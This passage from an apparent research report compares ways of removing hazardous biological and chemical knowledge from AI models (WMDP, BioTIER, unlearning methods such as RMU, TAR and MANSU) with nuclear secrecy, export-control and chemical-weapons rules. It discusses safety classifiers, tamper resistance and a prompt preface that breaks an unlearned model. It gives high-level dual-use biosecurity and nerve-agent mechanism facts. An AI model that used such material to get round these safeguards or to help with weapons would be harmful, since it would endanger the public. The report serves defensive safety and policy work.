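The rules differ on viral vectors, vaccine research and the history of weapons programmes. Some entries below are inferences from the published definitions, which don't address all three subjects directly.

| Rule | Viral vectors for gene therapy | Vaccine research | History of weapons programmes |
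|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP levels | Remove | Keep defensive knowledge, but remove some shared methods | Remove |
| BioTIER | Answer general questions; reserve engineering details for verified scientists | Answer general questions; reserve some virus methods for verified scientists | Answer general questions |
| Evo 2's exclusion | Leave out the vector viruses | Leave out the human viruses that vaccines target | Not applicable to DNA data |
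| Capabilities of concern | Flag vectors that evade immunity | Flag the design of viruses that escape immunity | Mostly not covered |
| Data levels | Restrict viral sequences and some functional data | Restrict functional data, except in an outbreak | No restriction |

Gene therapists use viral vectors to carry useful genes into patients' cells, and WMDP treats the whole field as yellow. Li and colleagues argue that widespread public access to information about vectors probably has little value and could do harm. That seems too dismissive, since students, doctors and patients considering gene therapy all have reasons to ask about it. BioTIER handles the subject better because it lets a model explain the principle to anyone and keep the engineering details for scientists.

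Sorting by function finds the most sensitive part of the field, but gene therapists also need that part. Both they and vaccine developers look for vectors that avoid patients' existing immunity, and Pannu and colleagues list such vectors as an example of concern. They also note that generating immune-evading viral variants was the only capability in their table that researchers had fully demonstrated by 2025. Some vaccines and therapies use adenoviruses to carry genes, but other adenoviruses make people ill. Because the data levels sort by virus family, measurements of how a harmless adenovirus vector avoids immunity could end up in level 3.

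Vaccine research is a harder test because the same data can be useful and dangerous. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the data levels to early 2020, when researchers were measuring how mutations in the coronavirus's spike protein affected its binding to human cells and its escape from antibodies. These data would probably have been in level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a significant, ongoing outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech chose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to grant the exception before the scale of the threat was clear.

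Excluding viruses altogether would also hinder defensive work between outbreaks. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep further trained an earlier ESM model on coronavirus spike proteins. The resulting system flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Anyone deciding which variant the next vaccine should target wants to predict immune escape, though an attacker might want to as well.

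WMDP and BioTIER contradict each other most sharply on the history of weapons programmes. WMDP treats this history as knowledge to remove and asks about the methods, pathogen strains and delivery systems of past attacks, although all of this is public. BioTIER lists general questions about bioweapons among those a model should never refuse. Level of detail explains part of the difference. A school textbook can say that Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and failed, without explaining how to succeed. A topic rule that removes both the history and the technical detail would leave historians and arms-control specialists with a worse model and probably make little difference to an attacker. An organism rule applied to prose could do even more damage, since removing every text about smallpox would also remove the story of its eradication.

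### How far experts agree

These conflicts raise the question of how consistently experts would classify the same item. Neither WMDP's expert checks nor BioTIER's consensus rule measures how often experts disagree. The consensus rule may also make the line look clearer than it is, because it excluded prompts on which reviewers still disagreed. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had to make subjective judgements about risk and that disputed cases may remain.

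BioTIER reports about 96% agreement among the three AI models that graded the answers. But those models judged only whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, which is much easier than judging whether the request was dangerous.

The best available sign of disagreement is therefore the difference between the rules. SecureBio researchers worked on both WMDP and BioTIER, but the history of weapons programmes should be removed under WMDP's 2024 rule, while models should answer general questions about it under BioTIER's 2026 rule.

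## How nuclear, export and research rules separate dangerous from general knowledge

Governments were separating dangerous from general knowledge long before anyone tried to remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model. US nuclear law restricts information based on its subject and level of detail, export controls restrict technology based on what it adds to a controlled capability, and research policy assesses experiments by their likely results. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates chemicals based on the purpose for which someone holds them. Unlike the AI benchmarks, these rules have been through decades of disputes over real cases.

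### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data are secret from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them, so they are called "born classified". Taken literally, the definition covers much of the physics of power reactors, and it is workable only because officials can remove information from the category.

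The regulations for doing this, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, include one list of subjects that officials presume to be secret and another of subjects they presume to be open. Basic science, including physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, is on the open list. Several other entries form pairs:

| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed secret |
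|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons |
| Production | General descriptions and theory of operation | Details of critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones don't need |
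| Weapons | General effects | Detailed designs and vulnerabilities |

The production row separates principle from detail, much as BioTIER does in biology. The materials row instead relies on a physical difference between civilian and military uses. An engineer handling plutonium needs to know how it behaves at room temperature, but few people outside weapons work need to know how it behaves in an explosion. Biology has few such differences, as the data on immune escape show.

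The lists are only a starting point. For new information, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification weighs seven criteria, including how widely known it already is, how much it would help another state or a terrorist group, and how much it would benefit the public. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, whereas WMDP errs towards removing too much.

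### High fences around narrow areas

Nuclear officials have often erred towards secrecy too. In *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or none for the rest. It also wanted anyone arguing for secrecy to bear the burden of proof.

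The argument was partly practical. The department estimated the direct cost of classification at nearly $100 million a year, and it held roughly 280 million classified pages, which would have taken almost 9,000 person-years to review by the usual methods. The National Research Council also found that officials had an incentive to classify too much, because they might be unable to undo the harm from a mistaken release. A developer publishing an open-weight model has a similar incentive, since it can't recall downloaded copies. The council proposed several remedies, including an experiment with artificial intelligence to find the documents most likely to contain Restricted Data.

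Which knowledge counts as dangerous depends on who might use it. After the Cold War, figures on the size of the US stockpile became less sensitive, but old and simple weapon designs became more sensitive. The Soviet Union already had such designs, but a less advanced country or a terrorist group might find them easier to build than modern ones. Similarly, a list of knowledge to remove from an AI model could leave out what a novice would find most useful if it were written with expert attackers in mind.

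The United States also has a middle category, unclassified controlled nuclear information, which Congress created in 1981. It was mainly meant to protect material such as the floor plans of nuclear sites, which firefighters without security clearances might need to see. Officials later extended it to a wide range of dual-use technology. Its supporters said it allowed more sharing than a choice between secrecy and full release. The National Research Council was not persuaded, because the criteria were hard to tell apart from those for classification and each new category drew effort away from protecting the most sensitive information. BioTIER's middle tier has the same appeal and could expand in the same way.

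### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous enough to suppress once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government and barred publication of the technical passages.

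Judge Robert Warren based his ruling partly on the combination of public facts, but he also found concepts in the article that did not appear in the public literature. Still, he gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising what was relevant and asking the right questions. As an example of such skill, he noted that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

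Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. He thought it might still help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build a bomb sooner. His reasoning applies the bottleneck view to a country that already has nearly everything else it needs.

The magazine soon asked Judge Warren to lift the ban. Officials had declassified two government reports by mistake and put them on open shelves at the Los Alamos library, and both sides agreed that one of them contained all three of the bomb's key concepts. Newspapers and magazines had also printed guesses about the bomb. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused, because Warren saw a marked difference between an accurate account of all three concepts and scattered mentions of ideas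 that might or might not matter. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, other newspapers published the information anyway, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether a government may suppress a combination of public facts.

### What export controls leave alone

US export rules restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals inside the United States. They protect published science far more than nuclear law does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology that comes out of fundamental research and is intended for publication. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that the research qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

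US export controls exempt fundamental research, following a principle that President Reagan set out in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify them if national security requires control. Because the definition depends on how scientists handle the work, dangerous results can qualify as well as harmless ones. A researcher who agrees to keep a result private can lose the exemption for it.

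Publishing information generally frees it from export control, but there are exceptions for some encryption code and certain firearm files. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a file that is ready to load into a machine to make a gun stays controlled even after it is posted online. Someone can use such a file without understanding it, which isn't true of an article about how guns work. A language model weakens this distinction because it may be able to turn a published explanation into a ready-to-use file or tailored instructions.

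Even when no exemption applies, many entries on the export control list cover only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. The export regulations give the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C together can make a version that runs at up to 399 megahertz, and adding methods D and E raises that to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though nobody could make the controlled product without A, B and C.

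Of these rules, this comes closest to an ideal removal method, which would delete D and E from a model and leave A, B and C. But the test needs a measurable threshold, and biology has no agreed equivalent of 400 megahertz. The test also works best if someone who has A, B and C can't easily work out D and E, but a model with enough general expertise might be able to.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 include a similar exemption. They list 23 AI technologies but exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would therefore regulate the transfer of AI technology but do little to limit what foreign users could learn by asking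 a model questions.

### Experiments of concern

Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data, and in the United States most control comes through conditions on research funding. The modern rules go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council report usually named after the chair of its committee, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should have a review before they begin or before publication. These are experiments that would:

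- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen easier to transmit
- change the range of hosts it can infect
- help it evade diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The Fink committee's list of seven subjects sorts research by function, and it influenced the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues want AI developers to test for. The committee meant the list to prompt a review by people who could weigh the benefits of a particular project. It did not propose suppressing everything known about the seven subjects. A removal method that used the list as a topic filter would skip that review and delete much of the research on drug resistance and vaccine failure that doctors rely on.

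By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. That year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US panel of the kind the Fink report had called for, proposed separating hazardous from benign knowledge within each team's paper. It recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

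The plan to withhold the most sensitive details didn't last. Public-health laboratories needed those details for surveillance, to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. There was also no working system for sharing the details only with people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months.

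The dispute over Fouchier's paper also showed that it can be unclear when the exemption for basic research applies. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the manuscript abroad, although European rules exempt basic scientific research. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

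US policy has since become broader and more detailed. The White House's May 2024 policy has two categories, the first with nine experimental outcomes and the second with four. Pannu and colleagues used these outcomes as their starting point. To fall in the first category, a project must involve a listed agent or toxin, be reasonably likely to produce one of the nine outcomes, and have results that could be misused to cause harm with little or no modification. The last condition resembles the "peculiarly responsible" test because it excludes work that is only distantly related to a weapon.

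On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order lists seven outcomes of its own, most of which resemble Fink's, but it adds the re-creation of extinct agents. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so laboratories still had to work with a policy the government had already decided to change. A developer that copied its removal rule from US research policy would have had to choose between two official definitions of dangerous research.

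### Sorting conversations about nuclear technology

The AI company Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models for weaknesses, then drew up a list of warning signs that was safe to share with a private company. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that separating these conversations is difficult because a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask similar questions.

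Anthropic and NNSA could not share user conversations or government secrets with each other, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic revised the system and repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

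The result for benign prompts is less certain than it looks. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the harmful share of the test was about 0.038/0.052, or 73%, which leaves about 80 benign prompts in a set of 300. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

When misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag 999 benign ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

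In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic does not give error rates for real conversations, which it describes as more complex than the test prompts.

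The project shows that a government can help a company distinguish dangerous from general knowledge without revealing the secrets that the distinction is based on. But the classifier can use a user's question and its context, which a removal method can't.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

The nuclear regulations explicitly address the problem the government raised against *The Progressive*, and divide it into two cases. In classification by association, combining two or more unclassified facts in a specific way produces a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large collection of unclassified items becomes sensitive because of its selection, arrangement or completeness.

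Officials can normally mark the secret portions of a document paragraph by paragraph. They never do this for a compilation that is secret only as a whole, because no single paragraph is secret. A filter that removes individual tokens from training data has the same problem, since there may be no dangerous token to remove. Checking combinations in advance is also impractical, because a thousand harmless facts form 499,500 pairs and many more groups of three or four.

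When facts are scattered across documents, secrecy rules depend on the effort and skill needed to combine them. Morland had to find his sources and judge which parts mattered. A language model has already learned from many of the relevant documents, and may also be able to make some of those judgements. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, one distance at a time. Some models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training document stated this. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns, but it shows that a model can still learn a fact when every document stating it has been removed from the training data.

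This argument has limits. A model can't easily reconstruct a secret if a crucial part was never public and is hard to derive. A reconstruction may also be wrong, and a user without expertise may be unable to tell. Warren relied on a similar point when he distinguished Morland's accurate account from published guesses. People with access to nuclear secrets also aren't allowed to confirm or correct what appears in the open literature, because even a comment can show which guess is right. A model that offered five conflicting answers would help much less than a model that could identify the correct answer. This protection is likely to weaken as models become better at checking their own reasoning.

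The older rules also differ on whether to restrict knowledge that is already public. Most of the texts that developers want to filter are public, and under the export exemptions nearly all of them would stay in the model. The National Research Council thought that public availability should weigh heavily in nuclear decisions but not settle them. It reported the argument that information "available" to experts who understand its significance may not be available in practice to less sophisticated groups. This argument justifies removal better than the claim that a model would otherwise reveal secrets, but it applies only where the model supplies expertise that the user lacks.

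Secrecy rules are also easier to correct than a trained model. The Energy Department must review its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose declassifying something. In 2026 the department's *Zero-Based Regulating* set out to make the classification regulations themselves expire unless the department extends them. Restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out of a model requires more training, and possibly a new model.

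Secrecy rules can also give people different levels of access. A scientist with a clearance can read what the public can't. To offer similar access to a model, a developer needs separate versions and a way of vetting users. Officials who want to release as much of a document as possible move the Restricted Data into a classified addendum. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is the removable module in gradient routing, but the public version could still draw dangerous conclusions from harmless texts.

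## Toxic agents, medicines and pesticides in chemistry

A weapon, a medicine and a pesticide can all act on the body in the same way. Chemical arms control therefore depends more on intended purpose than nuclear and export rules do, and sorting knowledge by topic works even less well in chemistry than in biology.

### One enzyme, three uses

Nerve cells signal to muscles by releasing acetylcholine, which an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase then breaks down. Sarin and other nerve agents block this enzyme. Acetylcholine builds up, the muscles stop responding normally, and the victim can stop breathing and die. Many insecticides kill insects by blocking the same enzyme, and can poison people too. The German chemists who discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s were looking for insecticides. Doctors also block the enzyme, using milder drugs at controlled doses. Donepezil and rivastigmine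 treat the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and pyridostigmine treats myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

If a developer removed everything about chemicals that block acetylcholinesterase, the model would lose knowledge of a standard treatment for Alzheimer's disease and much of what farmers and doctors need to know about pesticide poisoning. Removing only the material on nerve agents would preserve that knowledge, but the model would still lose information used in emergency medicine. Doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning with atropine, which blocks some effects of the excess acetylcholine, and with oximes, which can free the enzyme from the poison. Understanding why these drugs work requires knowing how the agent harms the body, and an attacker could use the same explanation.

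Li and colleagues count knowledge of how a toxic agent damages health as part of the threat. In their account of a chemical attack, the attacker needs it to choose between air, water and skin contact as the route of exposure. One WMDP question, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reprints, is "Why is saxitoxin toxic?" Saxitoxin is a poison that can build up in shellfish, so a toxicology course or a food inspector's training might include the same question.

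The largest category in WMDP's chemistry section is general knowledge, meaning the basic science of the target materials and their properties. It accounts for 127 of the 408 questions (31%), compared with 78 on synthesis. Another 21 questions cover how to confirm what a compound is, which forensic laboratories and weapons inspectors also need to know. A miscellaneous category includes how people are likely to respond after an attack, although WMDP's designers generally tried to leave out defensive knowledge.

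Other tests have the same overlap. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses questions on toxicity and safety from ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark, as one of its measures of hazardous chemical knowledge. Chemists rely on the same knowledge to avoid accidents, so a model that did badly on these questions could be more dangerous to use in a laboratory.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention uses intent

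The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, starts with a very broad definition of a toxic chemical. It includes any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This covers chlorine and, at a high enough dose, many medicines. The OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, publishes the definitions online.

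Under the treaty, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Arms-control lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, negotiators chose these chemicals for their toxicity, their history of use in warfare and their commercial usefulness. The schedules determine which facilities inspectors check and how strictly, but they don't define what a weapon is. A rule based on the schedules alone would miss chlorine, which is on none of them but is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas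 people with it. It would also wrongly classify sarin held by a laboratory as a weapon, because sarin is on the strictest schedule, even though a laboratory may hold a small amount to develop protection against it.

Inspectors can't observe intent, but they can compare what a facility holds with its stated business. The treaty sets some numerical limits for this. For example, a factory that produces a chemical from the strictest schedule as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons facility if that chemical makes up no more than 3% of the total product and the site is subject to declaration and inspection.

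### Why stored knowledge has no intent

A developer can't assess a fact about acetylcholinesterase in a language model's weights the way an inspector assesses a chemical, by checking the quantity held and the holder's stated business. The developer has to decide whether to remove the fact without knowing who will ask about it.

A data filter based on the author's purpose could remove manuals written for attackers and keep toxicology textbooks. This would probably take out some of the most explicit instructions with little harm to science. But a model can still learn the same mechanisms from the textbooks, and an attacker can ask about them just as easily.

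*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related argument using the example of a toxic molecule. A user who already has a recipe from elsewhere might need the model only to explain the hard parts. Another user might lack only one detail about a chemical reaction, and that detail is harmless by itself. Whether the model helps someone make the molecule therefore depends partly on what that person already knows. To rule out both kinds of help, a developer would have to remove much ordinary chemistry.

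Intent is easier to use when a safeguard judges a conversation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a classifier instructions based on the Convention. The classifier should flag conversations that link toxic chemicals to hostile use or give practical help with an attack, and pass those that clearly serve a permitted purpose. But users can lie about their purpose, so it should also flag a conversation framed as research if its content would still enable an attack.

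*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) considers both a chemical's schedule and the activity a user asks about. Its list of harmful topics includes acquiring a chemical from the strictest schedule or turning it into a weapon. General, educational and safety-related terms, such as those for protective equipment, are unlikely to count as harmful. A developer could also choose training texts by both substance and activity. This would be better than using a list of substances alone, but the developer would still have to decide what to do with a medical paper that explains how a nerve agent kills.

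### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Drug designers want molecules that treat a disease without poisoning the patient, so their software has to estimate toxicity. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within hours the model had generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known and novel toxic agents, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

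The experiment worked because a model can't avoid toxicity without some way of recognising it. The reversal changed how the model used knowledge it already had. Deleting that knowledge would have made the model less useful to an attacker, but would also have removed a safety check from drug design. A language model that helps chemists spot dangerous side effects presents a similar choice.

The result is good evidence that knowledge gathered entirely for safety can serve the opposite purpose, but weaker evidence about weapons. The candidates were computer predictions, and a formula is not enough to make a molecule. The model was also a specialised design tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much a general chatbot would help.

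### Why the WMDP team left chemistry alone

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from their models but chose not to try removing chemistry knowledge. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazards, but were less sure that the benefit of unlearning would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They don't argue this in detail, but the concern is reasonable because their questions include a lot of basic science.

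Li and colleagues also measured chemistry scores after using RMU, their unlearning method, on the other two subjects. The score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, stayed at 45.8%, while Mixtral-8x7B went from 55.2% to 54.7% and Yi-34B from 58.6% to 55.4%. RMU therefore did little damage to chemistry knowledge, but it also gave almost no protection against chemical misuse. An older method, SSD, cut Zephyr's chemistry score to 33.8%, but it also lowered the model's overall MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%, which suggests general damage.

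Li and colleagues also created practice tasks in which researchers make a model unlearn economics, law or physics. They chose these subjects because they were relatively separate from the rest of MMLU. Unlearning physics lowered the physics scores considerably and changed the mathematics scores only slightly. But unlearning a whole subject is easier than the problem in chemistry, where a developer wants to keep most of the subject.

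The case for removing chemistry knowledge may have become stronger since 2024, because models now contain more of it. GPT-4 scored 64.7% on the chemistry questions in the original tests. In Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 78.2% and 77%, and the company's own Beam scored 62.4%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that human experts averaged 43.3%. Removal may also do more harm than before, if chemists now rely on these models more.

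### The uses of potassium nitrate

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of that side effect in *Eraser*. They made Llama 2, an open model from Meta, less likely to produce answers about bomb-making, then asked it what potassium nitrate, an ingredient in some explosives, can be used for. The original model had listed nine uses, including fertiliser, food preservation and photography. The altered model mentioned only "several medical and industrial applications" and advised taking the substance under medical supervision.

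Lu and colleagues think unlearning a harmful text weakens a model's understanding of the things the text mentions. The training penalises the whole answer, including the names of ordinary materials such as potassium nitrate, and doesn't mark them as harmless in other contexts. Their example is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

Their remedy is to build a retain set from the harmful answers themselves. Another language model extracts the substances and objects that these answers mention, and a program inserts each one into a question asking, for example, what it is for or what category it belongs to. The original model answers the questions, and the unlearning process trains the altered model to give similar answers, which protects the ordinary knowledge that unlearning puts at risk.

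But even these questions can come close to covering hazardous knowledge. One of the ten templates is about where to find the substance. A gardener might well ask this about potassium nitrate, but if the substance is a restricted ingredient of a chemical weapon, the answer could fall under sourcing, a category with 41 questions in WMDP.

### What happened when researchers unlearned chemistry

Other researchers have since tried to unlearn chemistry, which Li and colleagues declined to do. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, unlearned it from Llama 3 with RMU and with their own method, TAR, which is meant to stop people from retraining the model to recover the knowledge. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compared several methods on newer models, including NPO, SimNPO and their own method, MANSU. NPO trains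 a model to avoid the target answers, and SimNPO is a simpler variant. MANSU finds the layers that contribute most to the target answers and changes only weights in those layers, about 3.2% of the total.

| Study | Model | Method | WMDP chemistry, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | RMU | 47.8% → 27.5% | 68.2% → 67.6% |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 47.8% → 28.4% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
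| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 53.3% → 25.3% | 60.3% → 53.8% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SimNPO | 53.3% → 23.3% | 60.3% → 19.5% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MANSU | 53.3% → 33.3% | 60.3% → 58.4% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | MANSU | 56.0% → 30.7% | 74.1% → 71.4% |

Unlearning can reduce the chemistry score to near chance. SimNPO did so by ruining the model, whose MMLU score fell below chance. NPO was almost as thorough and lowered MMLU by 6.5 points. MANSU lowered MMLU by only 1.9 points on the same model, but left 29% of the model's above-chance chemistry performance. The RMU result looks best, with nearly complete removal and a loss of 0.6 points on MMLU.

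But none of these MMLU scores measures the effect on ordinary chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues left subjects related to the target out of their MMLU score, so it would miss damage to neighbouring chemistry. Sadhu and colleagues report only general MMLU, in which chemistry is two of the 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, a fall of 25 points in both would lower the average by only 0.9 points. MANSU's loss of 1.9 points could therefore include severe damage to chemistry, or no damage to it at all.

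Sadhu and colleagues do report a more relevant figure, each model's score on a retain split of WMDP, which appears to come from the same pool of questions as the forget set. On Llama 3.1, MANSU lowered this chemistry score from 53.3% to 39.8%, and NPO lowered it to 26.9%. Both methods evidently affected answers to questions beyond those they targeted. But the retain questions are themselves a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a lower score on them doesn't show that the model lost pharmacology. A better test would report MMLU's chemistry subjects separately and add questions on drugs, pesticides and the treatment of poisoning.

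Studies of data filtering provide even less evidence about chemistry. Chen and colleagues filtered text on chemical weapons together with biological, nuclear and radiological material, so their results don't show the effect of filtering chemistry alone. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter only for biological threats. It passed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist to a classifier for a closer check. Choosing such terms would be harder in chemistry, because potassium nitrate appears in texts on fertiliser and food, and the names of nerve agents appear in guides to emergency medicine. A chemical blocklist would therefore either send many harmless documents to the classifier or miss hazardous ones that mention only common chemicals.

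## Choosing what to forget and what to keep

To apply a rule about dangerous knowledge to a model, someone has to turn the rule into data. Unlearning needs a forget set and a retain set, and data filtering needs a way to decide which of hundreds of millions of documents to leave out. The people who make these choices can easily move the boundary between hazardous and benign knowledge away from where the rule set it.

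### The WMDP papers

Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers on which they based the WMDP questions. For the retain set, they sampled papers from across general biology, leaving out everything in the forget set and using keywords to exclude papers on the biosecurity topics covered by the questions. The forget set contains 24,453 papers and the retain set 66,360.

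Whole papers are an imprecise proxy for hazardous knowledge. A paper that inspired one question about airborne transmission probably also explains what the virus is, how standard laboratory methods work and why a vaccine would help, and unlearning acts on all of this text. The keyword exclusions also remove harmless papers from the retain set if they share vocabulary with the target, so the set is weakest at protecting adjacent knowledge, which is most in need of protection. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between a "neighbor set" of texts related to the target and a "world set" of everything else. WMDP's biology retain set contains neighbours, but probably not the closest ones.

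For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues also considered level of detail. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass", then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks. Only passages that scored 9 or more went into the forget set. They instructed the model not to count textbooks and other resources that discuss attacks without enough detail to carry one out. They did not check the biology papers this way, although BioTIER later found level of detail useful for separating hazardous from benign knowledge in biology.

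### Why Wikipedia text became the retain set

Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts, so their main experiments used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, instead of their biology retain set. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set and holds it steady on the retain set. A passage about how viruses enter cells could appear in either set, and the two parts of the training would then work against each other. With closely related retain texts, the model relearned some of what it was supposed to lose.

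Using WikiText as the retain set made forgetting easier, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU then can't precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. Nothing in the training data marks ordinary virology as worth keeping, which probably helps explain why RMU removed introductory virology along with advanced virology. They published the unused biology and cybersecurity retain sets in the hope that later methods could use them better.

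Progress on this has been slow. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) still uses WikiText as the retain set for WMDP. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the original sets are difficult to work with, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. It instead uses questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the WMDP texts. Its retain set is half biology questions and answers and half WikiText.

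A model can keep its general knowledge and still fail when a harmless prompt mentions the removed topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model that had undergone RMU which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they put a short preface before the same question, containing words such as "biosecurity" that a vaccine researcher would often use, the model produced gibberish. It scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each one.

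Ling and colleagues propose RA², a method that also uses the retain set to change how the model processes forget texts. It moves the model's activity on a forget text towards the most similar activity that the retain texts produce, instead of scrambling it. With RA², the model scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU questions and 43.0% when a WMDP question came first. This is a considerable improvement, but the model still got many harmless questions wrong because of the text before them.

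### Four forget sets for one subject

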